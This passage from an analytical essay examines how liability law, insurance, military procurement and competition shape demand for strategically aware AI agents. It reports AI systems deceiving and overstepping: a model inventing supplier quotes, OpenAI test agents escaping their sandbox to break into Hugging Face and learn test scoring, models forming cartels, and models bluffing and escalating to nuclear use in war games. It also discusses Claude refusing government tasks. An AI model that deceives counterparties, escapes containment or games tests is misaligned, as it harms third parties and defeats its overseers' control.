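The surviving defence that a harm was unforeseeable could favour strategically aware systems. An agent that plans well may find a route its owner never imagined, and the owner can then claim that nobody could have predicted it. A manufacturer whose price predictor is off by 30% cannot make that claim. But the defence weakens as reports of similar behaviour accumulate. After Andon Labs published its account of Opus 5.5 inventing quotes for simulated suppliers, a company would find it harder to argue that the same behaviour by its own purchasing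 agent was unforeseeable.

### Europe's product liability directive

Moffatt had to show that Air Canada was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) removes that requirement for many injuries. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

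One of the directive's recitals (introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose) comes closer than the Canadian or Californian rule to penalising autonomy. Under this recital, a company whose product can start to behave unexpectedly is still liable for any harm that results. Courts also have to consider how a product's ability to keep learning after release affects its safety. A seller can't escape liability by proving that a defect appeared after release if the defect comes from software the seller still controls.

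The directive also increases the liability risk of selling opaque systems. A court must presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows this is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The seller may rebut the presumption, which should be easier with a fixed workflow and complete records than with an agent whose decisions nobody can reconstruct. Sellers therefore have a reason to prefer systems they can explain, although a neural network that predicts prices can be just as opaque as one that plans.

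The limits of the directive matter more for strategic agents. Only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless they use it exclusively for work;
- loss or corruption of data that they don't use for work.

The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. An understanding of leverage is useful mainly because it changes prices, contracts and market shares, so the harm it does will usually be financial. If the unrestricted purchasing agent pushes a foundry into a ruinous contract, the foundry can't claim compensation under the directive. If the agent buys a cheap casting that cracks and injures a householder, the manufacturer is liable for the defective pump, but it would be equally liable if the manager had chosen the casting herself.

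Other national rules may still cover a financial loss, but firms can use contracts to pass it on. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details will be responsible for any money it loses. But a company that sells an agent under its own brand can't use a contract to avoid the directive's liability for personal injury.

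The directive is due to apply to products companies put on the market from 9 December 2026, but national governments are unevenly prepared. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that less than four months before that date, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing it into national law. Twelve other countries had drafts, and five had made no publicly visible progress. Germany finished on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). In countries that miss the deadline, people who sue a private company will generally have to rely on the old national law until the new one takes effect.

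Germany's version allows courts to demand evidence from third parties, including suppliers and software providers, subject to protections for trade secrets. If a company sells an agent built on another developer's model, a court might therefore require that developer to produce records of what the agent did. Those records could be very useful to a claimant if they include the agent's plans.

Older products remain under the old rules, but a seller loses that protection if an update substantially modifies the product or if an AI system substantially modifies itself by continuing to learn. The directive treats the result as a new product, so a vendor that upgrades its purchasing workflow to a free agent in 2027 should expect the new rules to apply.

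The European Union also considered a separate law on AI liability, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, leaving the subject to national law and the product directive (Micallef Grimaud, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, 2026). Britain may move towards the European approach. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed in October to treat software and AI as products too, and that its final report is expected in late 2027.

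### Limits on pricing algorithms

Lawmakers have addressed financial harm more directly where software sets prices. Since January 2026, California's AB 325 has prohibited firms from using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or from coercing others into adopting the prices it recommends. The law covers an algorithm if two or more parties use it and it draws on competitors' data. New York has restricted software that coordinates rents between landlords. In November 2025, RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, agreed in a proposed settlement with the US Justice Department to stop using competitors' current non-public data to recommend rents.

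These limits cover shared data, agreements and coercion. They apply to simple formulas and frontier models alike, and they do not make strategic awareness or autonomy illegal.

American antitrust law generally doesn't prohibit firms from reacting to each other's prices without an agreement. The simple learning programs of Calvano and colleagues reached high prices without exchanging messages, while Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in simulated vending markets and left written proof. For a firm that wants to avoid prosecution, a program that can't write to competitors therefore has an advantage over an agent that can. But a strategically aware agent that understands the law well might also learn to avoid writing to competitors, and would then be harder to catch than either.

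### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reports that they were looking for answers that would help them pass a hacking test. METR, which evaluates AI models, later concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI found no malicious intent, and Hugging Face contained the breach.

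The agents took resources that served their purpose, and by some accounts they tried to hide it, so their behaviour resembles strategic awareness more than quoting a wrong fare does. But the incident is better evidence of hacking skill and autonomy than of an understanding of power over people. It is also weak evidence of what customers want, because nobody had bought these agents.

That makes it a difficult case for liability law. Hugging Face couldn't recover damages under the European directive because it is a company. The directive also exempts a manufacturer that proves it never put the product on the market or into service, and OpenAI could try to argue that this exemption covers a model under test. In California, OpenAI couldn't defend itself by arguing that its agents had acted autonomously, but Hugging Face would still need a legal ground for its claim, such as negligence.

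Some evidence could support such a claim. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI concluded that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier, and that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Damages might still be small. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed attacks by agents that left their test environments, but Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) notes that none had caused reported damage by late August.

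The incidents revived Europe's abandoned plans for AI liability rules. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing debate over who should be responsible for harm that agents cause, including during testing. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by late October, the centrist parties that support the Commission's president had split over new rules. One Green member of the European Parliament defended such rules by saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." OpenAI also paused some of its training, though no liability rule had required it to.

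### How existing insurance would respond

Insurers have to decide whether they cover attacks by AI agents. Reuters reports that several, including Beazley, QBE and MSIG, are reviewing whether an autonomous system fits their definition of an attacker.

When an AI agent attacks another party, the victim is probably better placed to claim on insurance than the company that ran the agent. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, explains that typical cyber policies cover unauthorised access regardless of who or what gained it. The cyber policy of the company that ran the agent won't automatically pay for an attack on somebody else, and its professional liability policy will generally require an alleged wrongful act by the company. An agent going rogue is unlikely to meet that requirement unless the company also failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or contain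 the damage.

Many policies also exclude intentional wrongdoing, which creates a problem specific to agents that plan. If the free purchasing agent deliberately deceives a foundry, the manufacturer's insurer might try to treat the deception as the manufacturer's own. Stewarts thinks policyholders should answer that intent is a state of a human mind. If insurers prevail, an agent that plans to deceive will be harder to insure than one that makes the same false statement by accident. This would come fairly close to penalizing strategic planning, though the penalty would depend on the agent's conduct rather than its knowledge.

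How an insurer counts events can matter as much as whether it covers them. Suppose an agent repeats the same $2,500 mistake with 400 customers, and the policy leaves the first $10,000 of each event to the manufacturer. The insurer pays $990,000 of the $1 million loss if the mistakes count as one event, but nothing if they count as 400 separate events. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so users of agents are likely to face disputes over how to count them.

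### Exclusions and new policies

Some insurers are adding AI exclusions to ordinary policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for commercial general liability policies with regulators in 49 American states. This figure doesn't measure how many policies in use contain the exclusions, and the article describes the rollout so far as limited.

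Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* cites an estimate by the insurance broker Aon that over 90% of insured AI risk falls under policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude it. But Verisk, whose standard forms many insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI this year and is considering more, including for agents. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it will advise clients to go elsewhere if they do. Marsh has an interest in the outcome because it earns its money by arranging cover.

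Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re covers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. That could be plenty for the pump manufacturer but not for a leading developer. Specialist insurers estimate a leading developer's potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody offers it. Both the estimate and Lewin-Smith's claim come from people who sell such insurance.

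A policy from Cowbell, due in January 2027, is closer to what the manufacturer would need. The National Law Review describes it as a separate product for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents. It may pay for misdirected transactions, runaway usage charges and claims by third parties when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or produces unsafe output. Covering these losses would lower *s* for a firm that gives an agent more freedom, though the firm would pay a premium.

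### Do insurers reward narrowing?

According to Bloomberg Law, some AI insurance policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. If the manufacturer had declared a workflow that ranks quotes and then let the same model negotiate, it could lose its cover. That risk makes moving from a workflow to a free agent more expensive than the change in permissions alone. The manufacturer could also lose its cover by upgrading to a newer model, even if the system's freedom to act stayed the same.

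A declared purpose can still be ambitious. The manufacturer could declare a frontier model that bargains with foundries over three years, and an insurer might accept it for a high enough premium. The restriction favours systems that do what their owners said they would do, regardless of how much those systems know.

Some policies exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder can't explain. These exclusions put the clearest pressure on the choice of model, rather than on the permissions around it. Read literally, they would exclude the frontier model in both the purchasing workflow and the free agent, leaving only something like a simple price formula. The manufacturer would then have a reason to avoid language models altogether, but no reason to prefer the workflow over the agent. Broad exclusions for any loss "arising out of" AI output have a similar effect, since they apply no matter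 how cautious the system is.

Whether narrowing pays will depend mostly on premiums. Assume that an insurer charges its average expected payout plus 40%, that a loss is always $50,000, and that it happens in one deal in 40,000 with the workflow and one in 15,000 with the free agent:

| | Workflow | Free agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per deal | $1.25 | $3.33 |
| Premium per deal | $1.75 | $4.67 |

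The difference in premiums would reduce the agent's $5 advantage by $2.92. If the insurer couldn't tell the two systems apart and charged every customer the same, the advantage would stay at $5, and the workflow's users would subsidise the agent's users.

Insurers may struggle to tell strategically aware systems from narrowed ones. To be 95% confident that an agent causes a serious loss in fewer than one deal in 10,000, an insurer would need to see about 30,000 deals without such a loss. The manufacturer could hardly collect that record alone, but an insurer could pool the deals of many customers. However, developers release new models every few months, and a record built on one model may be of little use in judging the next. Bloomberg Law lists limited loss history and rapid technical change among the insurance industry's problems.

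Testing can fill some of the gap. Hindustan Times reports that insurers often price AI policies using simulations of how likely a system is to make errors, which amounts to an informal audit. Brokers and insurers also expect to require safeguards as a condition of cover. Such an audit rewards reliability and control, and would penalise strategic awareness only if strategically aware agents did worse in the simulation, for example by deceiving simulated suppliers. If they made fewer mistakes than simpler agents, they would get the lower premium.

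### Losses that fall on other people

Grace expected buyers to choose more agency than is good for society because some of the harm falls on others. The limits of liability support this expectation, since a company can't pay more than it owns, victims often can't trace a loss to an agent, and small losses aren't worth a lawsuit.

Suppose the manufacturer has $20 million in assets and no insurance, and the free agent still earns it $5 more per deal. (The chances of a successful claim in this table are invented.)

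| Possible loss | Chance that victims get paid | Manufacturer's average payment | Risk it would accept | Risk if it paid in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 owed to one customer | 100% | $50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| $50,000 spread over 10,000 people | 2% | $1,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 10,000 |
| $500 million of disruption to others | 50% | $10 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 100 million |

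Liability works well in the first case, where one customer can see the loss and prove who caused it. In the second case, each person loses $5 and hardly anyone complains. German drivers were in roughly this position when they paid higher margins after petrol stations apparently adopted pricing software. In the third case, the manufacturer would go bankrupt and most victims would get nothing, so it accepts a risk fifty times higher than it would if it had to pay for all the harm.

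The second case is the most worrying when strategically aware agents are used in ordinary commerce. An agent that pursues profit and understands its surroundings can learn which harms lead to claims. It might deal honestly with a large customer that employs lawyers and subtly mislead a hundred small suppliers that don't. Its owner would see higher earnings and no increase in claims, and an insurer that prices by past claims would consider the agent safe.

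Large developers have more to lose than a pump manufacturer, and their executives may face personal claims. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a new White House task force on AI, suggested that insurance could help enforce the industry's voluntary agreement on internal controls. He argued that if a company had reported a safety problem internally, its insurer could in some circumstances refuse to cover the directors against lawsuits. This might make directors take such reports more seriously, but it might also make them reluctant to have the reports written.

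None of this extends to the kind of harm Carlsmith's argument is about. His fourth premise concerns damage of more than a trillion dollars, 20,000 times the limit on Munich Re's policy and far more than any developer could pay. A firm that expects to go bankrupt at $100 billion has no more financial reason to prevent a $1 trillion loss than a $100 billion one.

Some industry officials want the US government to provide a backstop for AI liability, according to Hindustan Times. A backstop could ensure that victims of a large accident get compensation. But unless developers paid for it at rates that rose with the risk they created, it would shift more of the loss to taxpayers and make a risky agent look profitable even if it failed more often.

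## What governments and armed forces want to buy

Armed forces are probably the customers most likely to want strategic awareness for its own sake, and not just because it comes with a cheap general model. They study what their adversaries want and fear, look for leverage over them, and decide where scarce ships and ammunition should go. A military headquarters can't plan a campaign without thinking this way, though the pump manufacturer can do most of its purchasing without it.

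### The Pentagon's projects

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the name the US Department of Defense now uses. It set up seven projects, each due to give a first demonstration within six months:

| Project | What the Pentagon wants from it | What the work seems to require |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Network | Agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" | Strategic awareness, at least for campaign planning |
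| Project Grant | Deterrence through "dynamic pressure with interpretable results" | A model of what an adversary fears, though people could do the planning |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster combat simulation, to stay ahead of adversaries that use AI | A model of an opponent |
| Swarm Forge | New ways of fighting with and against AI | Mostly tactical skill |
| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" | Engineering ability |
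| GenAI.mil | Leading AI models for three million staff | General capability |
| Enterprise Agents | Agents for office work | General capability and some autonomy |

A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The last column is a judgement based on one-sentence descriptions, and the finished systems may do less than those descriptions suggest.

Software can help with campaign planning without being strategically aware if it only analyses a scenario that somebody supplies. Suppose a commander has two plans for defending an island, with these invented chances of success:

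| | Enemy lands in the north | Enemy lands in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 90% | 30% |
| Plan B | 70% | 65% |

If the staff supply a scenario in which the enemy lands in the north, a system that evaluates only that scenario will recommend plan A. A system that predicts the enemy will notice the preparations and land where the defence is weaker will compare 30% with 65% and recommend plan B. Even this doesn't require strategic awareness, since AlphaGo also predicts its opponent's replies. But if the commander asks how to prevent the landing altogether, a good answer might be to offer a neighbouring government something in return for closing the port the enemy needs. To find that answer, a system has to represent who controls the port and what that control is worth.

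Thunderforge, an earlier Pentagon programme, falls somewhere between the two. In March 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, hired Scale AI to build a prototype. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the prototype was to combine Scale's agents with software from Anduril and a Microsoft language model, and go first to the commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* (2025) lists planning campaigns, testing battle scenarios and anticipating threats among its tasks. Planning a campaign against anticipated threats comes much closer to strategic awareness than testing a scenario, which is analysis.

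Scale AI promised "careful human supervision", so Thunderforge would be an adviser of the kind Drexler recommended, with a person choosing among the options. A contract announcement shows what the buyer hoped to get, not what the system can do. But the Incentives premise depends on what buyers want, and Carlsmith lists military strategy among the tasks that confer power.

Hegseth's strategy also calls for the newest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for future purchases. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This is demand for general capability, but a buyer who insists on the latest frontier model will get its strategic knowledge too. The strategy also requires modular systems, which resemble Drexler's bounded services, but the purpose is to let the Pentagon swap in better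 parts quickly.

### NATO and China

Other armed forces are buying or building similar tools. In 2025, NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and supports targeting and planning. Combining intelligence is mostly analysis, and officers can do the planning themselves.

A Chinese research project went further, though only in a laboratory. The South China Morning Post reported in June 2024 that researchers at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University had built an AI commander that took the role of the top human commander in simulated exercises and made its own plans. China's political leadership doesn't let AI command real forces, so the system had authority only within the simulation. The researchers also limited how much knowledge it could store, to imitate human forgetfulness. They had therefore narrowed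 its freedom to act and, slightly, its knowledge, but still gave it one of the most strategic jobs there is. A research system is weaker evidence of demand than a purchase, but it suggests that interest in such systems extends beyond the United States.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the most detailed account of what followed. In autumn 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance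 of Americans.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in either use, according to the radio station WFMD. The dispute was therefore more about who sets the limits than about any planned operation. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and none of them would ever hold a veto over it.

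At the same meeting, he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin noted that the second threat implied Anthropic was essential to national security, not a danger to it. Amodei refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. In March, the Pentagon formally designated it a supply chain risk under two different laws.

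Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. In August, Lin struck down one designation along with the wider bans, and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

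The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but it doesn't bar other agencies from buying it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

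### What the Pentagon penalised

The Pentagon clearly penalised a supplier that limited use, but the courts disagree about how much of the penalty was for the limits. Buying from another supplier would have been an ordinary customer's preference, and Judge Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to do so. She attributed the harsher measures to Anthropic's public criticism, while the appeals court rejected the claim of retaliation. The Pentagon had accepted both restrictions for about two years, during which it gave Anthropic a top secret clearance and praised Claude's performance. Its hostility to such limits may therefore reflect one administration's policy rather than the views of military buyers in general.

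Anthropic told the court that the full measures against it could cost it 50–100% of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Yet Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian news report, says Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, the most any company has raised in a listing. A developer with enough other customers can apparently afford to lose the Pentagon's business.

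None of this shows what the Pentagon would pay for strategic awareness, because neither restriction narrowed what Claude understood. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the usage policy was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic couldn't enforce it technically, see the Pentagon's prompts or change a model after delivery. The policy already permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, and neither of the two remaining restrictions would have stopped Claude from planning a campaign. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a November television interview in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. The terms he described go well beyond the two restrictions in Lin's account.

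The appeals court distinguished less sharply between the contract and the model. The majority pointed to Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, and thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a partisan commentary that names the wrong judge as the majority's author, describes Claude refusing tasks that involved threat assessments and intercepted material about violence. Claude had also refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025, when the agency used the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to resolve the problem.

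A model that refuses to write a threat assessment may still be able to write one. The Pentagon was therefore complaining about a capable model that might not follow instructions. Nobody had offered the Pentagon a model that lacked the ability, but it would presumably like such a model even less.

### Rules on human judgment and testing

Military buyers also have rules that limit what AI may do. The main American one is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons must undergo realistic testing, and senior officials must review many of them before development and again before use in the field. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot.

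The directive concerns weapons, so it has little bearing on a planning tool whose output goes to a commander. Where it does apply, it restricts a system's freedom to act but not its understanding of the enemy. It is also Pentagon policy, so a defense secretary can change it without asking Congress. The military still claims to follow the principle behind it. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military said people make the final decisions in that conflict.

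Testing slows purchases down. According to Lin's order, the Pentagon and cloud providers test each new version of Claude with prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its answers with people's, before the Pentagon approves it for operations. Hegseth's strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. But *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* reports that both congressional armed services committees put provisions on AI governance and model oversight into their versions of the 2026 defence bill.

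Commanders need dependable systems whatever the rules require. When then Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced an earlier AI strategy in 2023, she argued that "unsafe systems are ineffective systems", as Joint Base San Antonio reports. Dependability has been used to argue both for and against a supplier's restrictions. Amodei cited it as a reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, cited it against Anthropic, because an army can't easily plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. A commander can consistently want a system that makes fewer mistakes and also refuses less, but neither wish is a reason to want one that understands less about power.

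### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (January 2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested how five language models behave when they make a country's decisions. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each ran an imaginary country for 14 turns, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to a nuclear strike. The simulations began in peace, with an invasion or with a cyberattack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was the most violent.

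This study had no human players. Max Lamparth and colleagues later compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive, and their choices changed significantly with details of the scenario.

Newer models are better at strategy but no less prone to escalate. In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence*, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models reasoned about what the other side believed and sent signals they did not plan to follow. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games, and no model ever chose to give way, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare.

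Of these studies, Payne's comes closest to measuring strategic awareness, because his models reasoned explicitly about threats and credibility as they planned. His results are a good reason for a government not to let such a model command anything. They may also make the model more attractive as a simulated adversary in a project like Ender's Foundry, where officers want an opponent that bluffs. All of this took place in games where nobody could die, and the models may have detected that.

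### Civil agencies

A benefits office has no adversary to outmanoeuvre, and it has to justify its decisions to the people they affect. Under American administrative law, a court can overturn an agency's decision if the agency's explanation "runs counter to the evidence", a standard that Lin applied to the Pentagon's paperwork. The same law exempts military authority exercised in the field in time of war, so a campaign plan isn't subject to this kind of review.

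In April 2025, the White House budget office also required civil agencies that use AI for decisions with serious effects on people to test it first, assess its impact, maintain human oversight and offer a way to appeal. These requirements don't apply to national security systems. A civil agency can meet them more easily with a fixed scoring formula than with an AI agent whose reasoning changes from case to case, and strategic awareness would add little to assessing a disability claim.

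Simple systems can still fail badly. Australia's Robodebt scheme spread people's annual income evenly over the year to estimate what they had earned each fortnight, and used the result to demand unlawful repayments from hundreds of thousands of people. A narrow formula is easy to explain, which helped show that this one was wrong, but by then the scheme had been harming people for years.

Civil agencies also buy frontier models. In August 2025, Anthropic agreed to supply Claude to all three branches of the US government. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Securities and Exchange Commission were among the agencies that cut off access after Trump's order. Civil agencies therefore differ from the armed forces mostly in what they let a model decide, and less in which model they buy. Some civil work is also strategic. A trade ministry preparing for tariff negotiations has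 to know what the other government most needs to keep, and could use a strategically aware adviser almost as much as a general could.

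## Whether restraint can survive competition

A trade ministry would want a strategically aware adviser even more if it thought the other government already had one. Firms can face the same pressure. The pump manufacturer might be happy with its purchasing workflow until a competitor's unrestricted agent books the last spare capacity at the best foundry. If many firms reason like this, narrowed systems could be replaced in the most strategic work, even though most of their users would have preferred to keep them.

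### How competition could push out caution

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) count an AI race among four main sources of catastrophe. In such a race, competitive pressure drives people to deploy AI in unsafe ways, "despite this being in no one's best interest". They call this source of risk structural because nobody has to intend harm. They expect companies under this pressure to automate work, put profits before safety and come to depend on AI systems. In the long run, they think something like natural selection could favour AI systems with selfish traits.

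Restraint is also less likely to hold when there are more competitors. Hendrycks and colleagues point out, in a passage on dangerous biological research, that when many groups have a technology, the least cautious one may decide what happens. If five developers each independently had an 80% chance of holding back a risky system, all five would hold back only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

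*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the world without any AI system seizing power. Economies and states have served people partly because they needed people's work and cooperation. That need shrinks as firms and governments replace people with AI to keep up with one another, and no single firm can opt out without falling behind its competitors.

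Both arguments are mainly about autonomy, meaning how much work and control people hand over. They support Carlsmith's Incentives premise only where understanding power helps a system beat its rivals. That is likely in a contest for scarce foundry capacity, but not in processing customs forms, where the fastest and cheapest system wins. Gradual disempowerment could happen with systems that have no strategic awareness, so someone who rejects the premise would still have to worry about it.

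### A game with two firms

Suppose the pump manufacturer has one rival that buys from the same foundries. Each firm chooses between the purchasing workflow (narrow) and the free purchasing agent (broad). The table gives their yearly profits in units of $100,000, with the manufacturer's first. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Rival narrow | Rival broad |
|---|---|---|
| **Manufacturer narrow** | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
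| **Manufacturer broad** | 14, 4 | 8, 8 |

If one firm uses an agent and its competitor uses a workflow, the firm with the agent wins most of the scarce capacity. If both firms use agents, the advantages mostly cancel, as the better prices did in Project Deal, and both firms have to pay for the agents and their mistakes.

Whatever the rival does, the manufacturer earns 4 more with the agent. It earns 14 instead of 10 if the rival uses a workflow, and 8 instead of 4 if the rival uses an agent too. Economists call such a choice dominant. The rival reasons the same way, so both use agents and earn 8 each, although each would have earned 10 by both keeping their workflows.

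Liability can change this. If using the agent costs a firm an average of 5 a year in compensation, the firm nets 9 when its rival uses the workflow and 3 when its rival also uses the agent. With the workflow it would net 10 and 4, so the workflow becomes the dominant choice. Both firms then use the workflow, and neither pays compensation.

If the average cost is only 2, the agent earns a firm 12 when its rival uses the narrowed system and 6 when its rival also uses the agent, so the agent is again the dominant choice. Both firms use it and earn 6 each, less than they would earn without liability. A charge has to exceed 4 to change either firm's choice, and a smaller one only reduces their earnings.

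If an agent causes 10 units of harm a year, its owner pays 5 units when victims recover half their losses and 2 when they recover a fifth.

A charge that applies to only one of the firms is worse for that firm than no charge. If the manufacturer would have to pay 5 to use the agent and a foreign rival would pay nothing, the manufacturer keeps its workflow and earns 4, while the rival uses the agent and earns 14.

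### What the game leaves out

The game leaves out trust. Foundries might offer better terms to a customer if a person approves its offers, because they would worry less about bluffs. If those terms were worth 5 a year, the workflow would earn 15 against another workflow and 9 against an agent, while the agent would earn 14 and 8 against the same opponents. Both firms would then choose the workflow without any law. This would work only if the foundries knew which system they were dealing with and cared about the difference.

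The game also assumes that the two firms need the same kind of castings. If they needed different kinds, the manufacturer with a workflow might lose much less to a rival with an agent, and earn 9 instead of 4. Each firm's best choice would then be the opposite of its rival's, so one would use an agent and the other a workflow. Narrowed systems would keep part of the market, probably the part with the least rivalry.

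Firms also meet more than once. Suppose each promises to stay narrow as long as the other does, and to use an agent forever after the other breaks the promise. Let δ be how much a firm values next year's profit relative to this year's. Keeping the promise pays if

10 / (1 − δ) ≥ 14 + 8δ / (1 − δ)

which is true when δ is at least 2/3. Most established firms care more than that about next year, so restraint could last. But if the rival takes three years to notice a broken promise, the cheat earns 14 three times before the punishment starts, and δ has to be at least 0.87. If one year's lead could decide the whole contest, there may be no later years in which to punish anyone.

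Finally, the table assumes that broad deployment leaves both firms worse off. If the agents found enough deals that helped both foundries and manufacturers, the last cell might be 12, 12. Neither firm would have reason to regret the change, and only outsiders who bore the risk would object.

### What developers held back in 2026

AI developers compete in a similar way, and several of them restrained themselves in 2026. In February of that year, however, Anthropic dropped its promise, made in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a blog essay, the new version of the policy offered nonbinding safety goals, recurring risk reports and outside review in certain cases. It also recast some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry.

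Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". TechTrenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, reports that he also argued that one company's pause doesn't make the world safer while the others move ahead quickly. In the game, a company that pauses alone is the firm that stays narrow and earns 4 while its rival deploys a broad system anyway. Kaplan's argument is strong if rivals ignore what Anthropic does, but weaker if they would have copied a pause or if much of the danger comes from Anthropic's own models.

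Developers nevertheless held back several models or training runs during the year:

| What the developer held back | Period | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos | February to June | Release with safeguards |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | Reported in August | No plan to release it |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | October release cancelled | GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| Initial training of Anthropic's next model | November to at least January | Longer delay possible |

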